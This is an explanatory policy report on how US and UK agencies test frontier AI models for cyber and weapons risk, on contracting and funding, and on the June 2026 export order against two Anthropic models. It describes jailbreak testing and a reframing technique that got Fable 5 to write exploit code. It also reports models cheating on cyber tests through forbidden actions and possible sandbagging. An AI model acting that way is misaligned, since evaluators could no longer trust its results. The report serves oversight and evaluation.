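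These studies are most useful for biological and chemical weapons, where someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. A model may answer every question about a procedure correctly and still be little help to a beginner who cannot carry it out. Volunteers work on a harmless task that requires similar skills, because no responsible tester would let them make a weapon. They may also be less determined than a terrorist group or less skilled than a state laboratory. The studies take so long that developers may have replaced the model before the results are ready.

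Small groups also make the results uncertain. If 4 of 20 people succeed without a model and 8 of 20 succeed with it, the success rate is twice as high with the model. But a gap at least that large would appear in about 30% of such studies even if the model made no difference.

### Safeguard tests

In a safeguard test, evaluators send harmful requests to the public version of a model, with and without known jailbreaks. They score how often it complies and how much relevant detail it provides.

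CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious cyber requests, sending them both plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require a working attack but don't state a malicious purpose. A company claiming that the model's safeguards are strong and a critic claiming that they are weak could each accurately cite one of these results.

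A model can have a high compliance score without being dangerous. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer can count as much as a correct one. A low score can also understate the risk, because attackers may find a jailbreak that the testers did not try. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. People disagree about how much one successful jailbreak matters, as the dispute over Anthropic's Fable model showed in June. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model altogether, so CAISI treats its result for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

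Developers can reduce safeguards to different degrees. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed American models without the filters around them, but the models kept the refusals they had learned in training, so their scores may understate their ability.

### The choice of tests

In May 2026 CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, the model looked about as capable as American models from two months earlier. On CAISI's nine benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

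CAISI had good reasons to prefer its own figure. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not select them for their results, and two of the nine used private tasks, whose answers a model is less likely to have memorized in training. But outsiders cannot check private tasks, and CAISI's mandate includes defending American companies. Britain's AISI, which has no such mandate, put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. That gap is somewhat smaller than the one CAISI found, but the two figures are not directly comparable because AISI measured only cyber ability and CAISI combined five subjects.

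To combine them, CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, a method for marking school exams in which candidates may have answered different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results and puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time.

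A single total is convenient for officials but hides differences between subjects. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, so a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking can get the same total as one with the opposite strengths. An official worried about cyber-attacks would learn more from the CTF-Archive scores, which were 71% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and inferred the results of the rest.

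In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a wider attempt to deal with leaked test data (NIST, 2026). Researchers and companies submit original datasets that nobody else can see, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and scores every model the same way. It intends to publish a leaderboard that includes measures of uncertainty. AITE may eventually offer hundreds of tests, but it began with three and with results from a single model, according to its road map (NIST, 2026).

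In the first AITE tasks, models analyse images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the tasks do not measure whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a weapon. Even for image analysis, NIST's *FAQs* caution readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. The same caution applies to security tests, whose users nearly always want to know about a target that the testers did not include.

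### Attempts, budgets and scoring rules

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model gets ten attempts at a simulated network and succeeds twice. The best estimate of its success rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Two or more successes would be very unlikely if the true rate were below that range, as would two or fewer if it were above. The result is therefore compatible with a model that almost always fails and with one that succeeds more than half the time.

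Suppose the true success rate is 20%. The probability that all ten attempts fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. Whether the model crosses a threshold then depends largely on the rule.

| Rule for crossing the threshold | Chance that this model crosses it |
|---|---|
| Succeed in a single attempt | 20% |
| Succeed at least once in 3 attempts | 49% |
| Succeed at least once in 10 attempts | 89% |
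| Succeed at least once in 20 attempts | 99% |
| Succeed at least 5 times in 10 attempts | 3% |

Each of these rules can reasonably be defended. Counting any success makes sense when attackers can try as often as they like, because they need to succeed only once. Reliability matters more if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

The computing budget can also change the outcome. If a larger budget raised the model's true success rate from 20% to 50%, its chance of passing the strictest rule in the table would rise from 3% to 62%. If a smaller budget cut the rate to 5%, its chance of at least one success in ten would fall from 89% to 40%.

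Real evaluations differ in these ways. AISI measures cyber progress partly by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% or 50% reliability. The 80% standard gives a shorter length for the same model. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's February estimate allowed 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the February limit, AISI would very probably have recorded repeated failures for Astra, which never failed in the actual test. AISI has found that raising token limits changes both a model's measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

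Small samples also make some published comparisons look firmer than they are. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The version that AISI tested in April finished it in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a third of the time. Better evidence of an improvement is that the newer version also solved a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. The Zero Energy result is much clearer, because 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, with the same 95% confidence.

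These intervals cover only chance variation between attempts. They do not cover mistakes in the set-up, so the faulty router affects what the 12 successes mean but does not widen the interval. They also do not cover unexplained differences between tests. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report on that model and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden to reach the goal. In July it said that every model it had tested on cyber tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Counting such runs as successes may exaggerate the model's hacking skill, but counting them as failures may discard evidence about how it would behave in a real attack,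 where no rules apply. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, and AISI has tested ten ways of detecting this.

### From a score to a decision

A well-run test can show whether a model completes a particular task, how often, at what cost, and how it compares with other models under the same conditions. It can also show whether the model's safeguards stopped the requests the testers tried. Officials deciding on access need answers to at least three further questions.

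The first question is how much risk to accept. No benchmark measures, in a common unit, both the harm criminals might do with a model and the loss to honest users if it were unavailable. The cut-off officials choose therefore depends partly on which mistake they fear more. Officials who mainly fear missing a dangerous model will prefer a rule that counts a single success, while those more worried about delaying a useful product will ask for reliable success against live defenders.

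The companies' own thresholds involve the same kind of judgement. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. During early testing of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level, so it had to decide whether to treat an unproven danger as real. AISI later said the Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. That reading is fair if "hardened" describes only how a network is built, but less certain if it also implies that people are defending the network.

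The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that no outside experts can catch errors in the American system, because the NSA director both helps set the standard and applies it. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but whether to set the threshold at one success in ten attempts or five is a policy choice, and an agency or adviser could influence it without altering any test result. An adviser who wants a model restricted can cite 12 successes in 12 runs, while one who wants it released can point out that the test included no defenders.

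Officials also need to know whether rival models add the same risk, because restricting one model achieves little if attackers can easily use another. Tests help a good deal with this if testers give every model the same budget and treat safeguards the same way. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI's evaluation suggested the gains in cyber ability were not confined to one model family. By July, four closed models that anyone could buy had solved "The Last Ones".

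The choice of test and cut-off can make rival models look different. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview reaches 50% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 does not, but both reach 60% on CTF-Archive. If officials chose the test after seeing the scores, they could single out one company's model and still cite a genuine measurement.

Forecasts of how soon others will catch up are less reliable than comparisons of existing models. AISI warned that its estimate of the gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If that is right, restricting Astra would delay wider access to such abilities by months rather than years.

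The hardest of the three questions is whether those months would help defenders more than attackers. AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder, and there is some evidence that they can use it. In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. But an organisation gains from such a restriction only if it has access to the model and staff to make the repairs. The NCSC now advises patching within hours, which many organisations can't do.

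Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an attack by OpenAI models in July 2026, the safeguards on American frontier models hampered its work. According to Axios, it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 instead. CAISI had correctly found in its tests that GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best American models but more willing to help with hacking tasks, and during the incident that willingness was more useful to Hugging Face than the extra ability.

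## How testing is paid for and contracts are awarded

Running a model through a security test can be cheap. At AISI's median of $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in model usage. The larger costs are probably the months of expert work needed to build a test and, for classified work, secure computers that can run the model.

The table lists several kinds of arrangement that US agencies use to obtain models, tests and computers. It also includes agreements to develop AI for defence work, because people often confuse them with testing contracts.

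| Arrangement | Who chooses the partner | Competition | What the public sees | Who can protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid research agreement | Both sides, by consent | Not required | Usually an announcement, seldom the text | Almost nobody |
| Purchase of model use or computing power | The buying agency | Required, with exceptions | Suppliers and prices, unless classified | Companies that lost or could not bid |
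| Contract with an outside evaluator | The buying agency | Required, with exceptions | Subject, value and winner, unless classified | Losing bidders, except on many small orders |
| Pentagon prototype agreement | The Pentagon | Required where practicable | A short notice and an award record | Rivals, on narrow grounds |

### Research agreements without payment

CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with five developers. A spokesperson called the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what each side intends to do and usually commits no money. In effect, the developer provides its model and CAISI contributes staff time.

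CAISI does not hold a competition for its agreements with developers because the government is not buying anything. This also leaves rivals with nothing to protest, since the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts, generally deals only with purchases. A developer without an agreement can ask CAISI for one but cannot force it to sign.

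A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is more formal. Under the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and inventions to joint research. It may not give money to a non-federal partner, but the partner may pay the laboratory. Laboratories must give small businesses special consideration but need not hold a competition. They can keep some results confidential for up to five years.

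CAISI signed a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with confidential data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous measurement even when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay secret. OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets a researcher run a calculation on someone else's data and see only the result. If the approach works for frontier models, the government could test a model without seeing the developer's weights or revealing its own test questions. CAISI cannot pay OpenMined under this agreement, though it could hire the nonprofit under a separate contract.

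The same month, CAISI signed an MOU with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate models on USAi, a platform where agencies try out and adopt AI systems. The work covers performance and security in everyday government tasks, and is much broader than tests for hacking or weapons knowledge. CAISI's methods may now influence what agencies buy, which gives developers a commercial reason to care about them.

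### Buying model use and computing power

Ordinary purchases come under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which requires "full and open competition" unless an exception applies. An agency may, for example, buy from a single source if only one company can do the work, if the need is unusually urgent, or if advertising the need would endanger national security. Officials must justify most such purchases in writing and normally publish the justification. A losing bidder, or a company the agency wrongly prevented from bidding, can protest to the GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A prompt protest to the GAO usually stops work on the contract until the GAO decides, which it must do within 100 days.

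Agencies can buy access to commercial models through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose terms GSA has already negotiated. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced a price of $1 per agency for ChatGPT. According to GSA, Anthropic offered Claude at the same price for up to a year, with technical support included. The following month, xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42 per agency, which GSA called its lowest price so far. These prices don't cover the cost of the service. The companies may hope that agencies will depend on their products and pay more later.

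A subscription does not replace CAISI's agreements, since a customer normally gets a released model with its safeguards on. CAISI can download open-weight models without anyone's consent, but it needs powerful computers to run them. In March 2026 it looked for companies that could host the models, as MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reported. The notice, NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), was market research and did not commit the government to buying anything.

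In May 2026 the New York Times, citing current and former US officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the intelligence agencies (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). People in the White House and Congress were concerned that a chip shortage was causing the agencies to fall behind in both testing and using new models. According to The Next Web, the money would fund federal data centres for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and would benefit agencies including the CIA and the NSA.

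The $9 billion covers several agencies and equipment that they would also use for espionage, so it is not the cost of the NSA's testing. The White House approved the request, but that does not show that anyone has spent the money. The testing may still be expensive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests, and reported that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. But the government publishes total intelligence spending without the NSA's share, so outsiders can't check a claim that the agency's testing costs billions.

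### Contracts with outside evaluators

CAISI's purchases of outside expertise are small and easier to trace. In September 2025 NIST hired Analygence to develop tasks for measuring frontier models' cyber abilities. The order is worth up to $2,095,338 over a year, according to HigherGov's *Delivery Order 1333ND25FNB100145*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards. NIST reserved the work for small businesses and received two bids.

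NIST placed the order under an existing arrangement for cybersecurity support, so only companies already in that arrangement could compete. A new contract would have been open to more companies. The losing bidder also had little recourse, because the GAO can hear most protests about civilian agency orders of this kind only if the order is worth more than $10 million.

NIST chose several companies in August 2025 for chemical and biological tests of AI models, after publishing a solicitation. It gave them "basic ordering agreements" with a combined ceiling of $3 million, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). A basic ordering agreement sets the terms for future orders but does not oblige the agency to place any, so the companies may receive much less than the ceiling. One of them, the Texas company Signature Science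 (2025), said it would apply its knowledge of biological and chemical threats to evaluating how people might misuse AI models.

These records show what NIST wanted, who won and how much it might spend, but not the test questions. Standard award records also omit a contractor's other clients, so readers cannot tell from them whether an evaluator works for the companies whose models it helps test.

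The public record is much less useful for the NSA, because federal agencies do not have to enter a contract in the public database if the entry would reveal classified information. A lack of NSA testing contracts in the database would therefore not show that the agency does all its testing itself. The same caution applies to AISI, because British law requires public bodies to publish notices for most large contracts but exempts some on national security grounds. AISI had outside help from SpecterOps in building Zero Energy.

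### The Pentagon's awards to four developers

The best-known AI awards of 2025 were for using AI in defence work rather than testing it. In June and July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to CDAO (2025). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported that Google's contribution would include its specialised AI chips and cloud infrastructure.

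The Pentagon used "other transaction" agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as legally binding and flexible, without all the regulations that apply to traditional contracts. Congress created them partly to attract companies that would not accept the Pentagon's usual accounting and paperwork. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code allows the Pentagon to use one for a prototype if, for example, a "nontraditional" defence contractor plays a significant part. A company counts as nontraditional if it has not recently done defence work under the full federal cost accounting rules, so a very large technology company can qualify.

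The section requires competition only "to the maximum extent practicable". It also lets the Pentagon move from a successful prototype to full production without another competition if it chose the prototype's developer competitively. The first selection can therefore matter much more than the size of the prototype suggests.

#### The sums committed

The $200 million figures are ceilings. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives that value for each of three agreements but states that the department was obligating, or legally committing, only $1,999,998 to each. The notice for OpenAI's agreement the previous month gave the same figures. The four agreements could therefore be reported as $800 million in awards when the government had committed slightly less than $8 million.

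By the following spring, the Pentagon had still obligated only about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, which had a $200 million ceiling, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, last updated on 31 March 2026. The potential value had risen by one dollar, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The Pentagon may have spent more with OpenAI under other agreements. In October 2025, for example, US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to the company for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*.

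Official documents also differ on some basic terms. The July notice gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for Anthropic's work, but Anthropic said its agreement was for two years, and HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* lists an end date of July 2027. The notice also names the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco and doesn't mention xAI, the company named in the CDAO's announcement. These are almost certainly the same award, since the date, ceiling and purpose match.

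#### Whether the awards were competitive

The award records for OpenAI and Anthropic list both agreements as "competed" through a "program solicitation", a general invitation to propose projects. OpenAI's record lists the number of bidders as "not applicable". In its July notice, the Pentagon did not report how many offers it received for the three AI agreements or whether any came from a single source. On the same page, it reported four offers for a contract to maintain an Oklahoma air base and explained that it had bought a laser detection system from a single source.

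Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned the xAI award in September 2025. According to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), a former Pentagon contracting official had said the award "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had worked in the administration with access to sensitive contracting data, and Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him during that time.

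This is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of favouritism. A company can enter an open solicitation late, and DefenseScoop noted that Musk had recently fallen out with Trump. xAI also received the same contract ceiling as three competitors. The selection documents would help settle the matter by showing when each company applied and how officials judged the proposals, information that is missing from the notice and award records.

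A rejected rival would have had trouble forcing the Pentagon to explain its choice. The GAO will consider whether an agency was entitled to use an other transaction agreement, but it does not normally review the choice of winner. Judges on the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about when they can hear such cases. The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down in 2026 over the terms of use, which are a separate matter from how it chose the company.

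### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI lends CAISI its models for testing and also sells the military access to them. One of its customers is Cyber Command, which has long customarily had the same leader as the NSA. The NSA director decides which models the June order covers. Anthropic has been in a similar position, with models under test at CAISI and a Pentagon agreement.

It is hard to predict which way such a conflict will push a decision. An agency that relies on a model may be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass its supplier, or it may exaggerate the model's dangers to keep a useful tool away from others. Separating the people who buy models from those who judge them would reduce both risks. CAISI is closer to this separation than the NSA is, though its work with GSA brings it nearer to purchasing.

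Developers can also supply the tools for testing their rivals. Evaluators often use one model to grade another's answers because there are too many for people to read. If Anthropic's model graded OpenAI's, it could give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, even if Anthropic didn't intend it to. Evaluators can limit this bias by using graders from several companies and having people check a sample. A cloud company that hosted open-weight models for CAISI might also sell a competing model, and could learn from the traffic what CAISI was testing.

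Outside evaluators may also have conflicts of interest. An evaluator that also advises a developer could judge its client leniently, design a test that suits the client's model, or use one company's secrets to help another. Federal procurement rules require contracting officers to look for such conflicts before awarding a contract and to avoid or reduce them. The rules cover purchases such as the Analygence order but do not automatically apply to an MOU or an other transaction agreement. Officials have to write protections against conflicts into those agreements.

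Even an evaluator with no financial ties to developers depends on them. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argued that outside auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely control, and that most people able to evaluate frontier systems work for those companies. Hatheway put the private share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80%. VandeHei reported that later in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The voluntary warning gave the government time to act, but officials cannot count on every developer to provide one.

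### Public money or fees

Taxpayers fund CAISI. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, put CAISI's operating funds at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years. The Analygence order alone could cost a fifth of that annual amount. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has estimated the cost of CAISI's official tasks and proposed ways for Congress and the executive branch to fund them properly.

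CAISI is publicly funded, so it does not need the developers' money, but it depends on politicians for its budget. According to Granted AI, the administration proposed cuts that would have gutted CAISI, and Congress rejected them. An administration that dislikes a tester's findings can try to cut the tester's budget without disputing the findings.

Congress could instead charge developers. If the five companies with CAISI agreements each paid $2 million a year, they would double its operating money. The Pentagon committed roughly $2 million to each of four developers in 2025. CAISI might not need a new law to accept contributions, since a laboratory can take money from a partner under a CRADA. But voluntary payments would make CAISI more dependent on the companies it tests, because a company could threaten to stop paying.

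Drug regulation offers a precedent for compulsory fees. Hatheway pointed out that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas AI has no equivalent safeguard. The companies pay for those trials, and since 1992 they have paid the FDA fees to review the results. The fees now cover more than half the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. Critics worry that this makes the agency too attentive to the industry, which negotiates review deadlines with it every five years. But a company can't avoid the fee by choosing a friendlier reviewer, because it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug.

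American AI developers do not need CAISI's approval, so a charge for each test would give them a reason to skip testing. An annual levy on all large developers would avoid this, because each company would owe the same amount whether or not it submitted a model. The levy would be hard to collect from foreign companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose open-weight models CAISI can test without their help. American developers or taxpayers would probably have to pay for those tests.

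## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export order requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Unlike a testing agreement or a government contract, which a developer can decline, the order was legally binding. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later.

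### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders of important software. Fable 5 went on general sale. Its protections against hacking include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

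According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the launch several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

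Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

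Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump approved the restriction.

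Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

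Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. It did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users. Its older models stayed available. AISI, which had been evaluating the new models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

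### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick in later rounds. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction.

Outsiders also pressed for a reversal. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported. They argued mainly that the order took a valuable tool away from defenders. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

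On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a model would reach someone the government wanted to exclude. Lutnick found the safeguards adequate for these users. His letter left Fable 5 restricted, so for four days only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was back in use.

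Anthropic announced on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed the change on X. Lutnick attached conditions, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models.

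Anthropic's own announcement contains four broader commitments:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own staff on hand.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its replacement safeguards for testing.
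- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supply "a significant compute allocation" for official testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Its promise of computing power means it will now supply some of the resources for government tests of its own models, a few weeks after the government shut down its main product. Anthropic did not say what would happen if it broke a commitment.

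S&P Global (2026) later wrote that Commerce had "partially reversed" the restriction. This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that the controls on both models had ended. The wording may reflect the fact that only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about other partners in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed an export licence to give them access.

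### Competing explanations

David Sacks, who by then advised Trump from outside the government, gave the administration's fullest public account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the administration had issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. The table compares statements by Sacks and government officials with Anthropic's account.

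| Point in dispute | Sacks and other officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | The cyber abilities of Mythos, including the "operability of a cyber weapon" | Routine defensive work that revealed some simple flaws |
| Whether other models posed the same danger | No, because they were below the level of Mythos | Yes, since GPT-5.5 and weaker models could find the same flaws |
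| What officials asked for | A fix or a withdrawal | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, according to a source at the company |
| Whether Anthropic took it seriously | No, it put its consumer product ahead of safety | Yes, but a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall |

People outside the government who saw Amazon's report or were told about it mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read a copy that Anthropic gave her. According to The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2026), she concluded that Fable refused a direct request to review deliberately insecure code for security problems, but complied when the testers presented the task as repair work and took some further steps by hand. She considered this the model "working as intended", and in her own post she asked the government to lift the controls. She said that Anthropic was not paying her, though the company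 chose her as a reader. Andrew Morris of GreyNoise Intelligence, another security company, thought the output was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire.

The officials' concern still had some basis. Amazon worried mainly that Fable would write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, according to people familiar with its findings cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams use these programs to check that a flaw is real and that their repair works, but attackers can use them as a starting point. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but it later acknowledged that Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw in one case.

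Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable's demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but they are specific enough for a rival or a government laboratory to check.

Weak models can find easy flaws, so a test on deliberately insecure code does not distinguish them from strong ones. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon had not demonstrated any ability unique to Mythos, but weaker evidence that the same jailbreak would have failed on a difficult target, where Fable's greater skill would matter. A more direct test would use the jailbreak on flaws that only Mythos-class models can exploit.

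The repair gives some support to both sides. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The flaw was therefore largely fixable, as Sacks had maintained. But Anthropic announced the fix more than two weeks after the order. If officials did set a 90-minute deadline, the company could realistically have met it only by withdrawing the product.

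#### The suspicion of access from China

The jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model's users were approved partners who already had many of the abilities that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block. A simple explanation is that the two products share one underlying model. Semafor, citing a single unnamed source, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

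The Washington Post gave a more detailed account, in which Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add to Glasswing and the administration approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 others already had access. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the Post, reported that Anthropic took several days to name the additional organisations and that officials began to consider export controls during the delay. One of the organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK said there was no basis for linking it to China.

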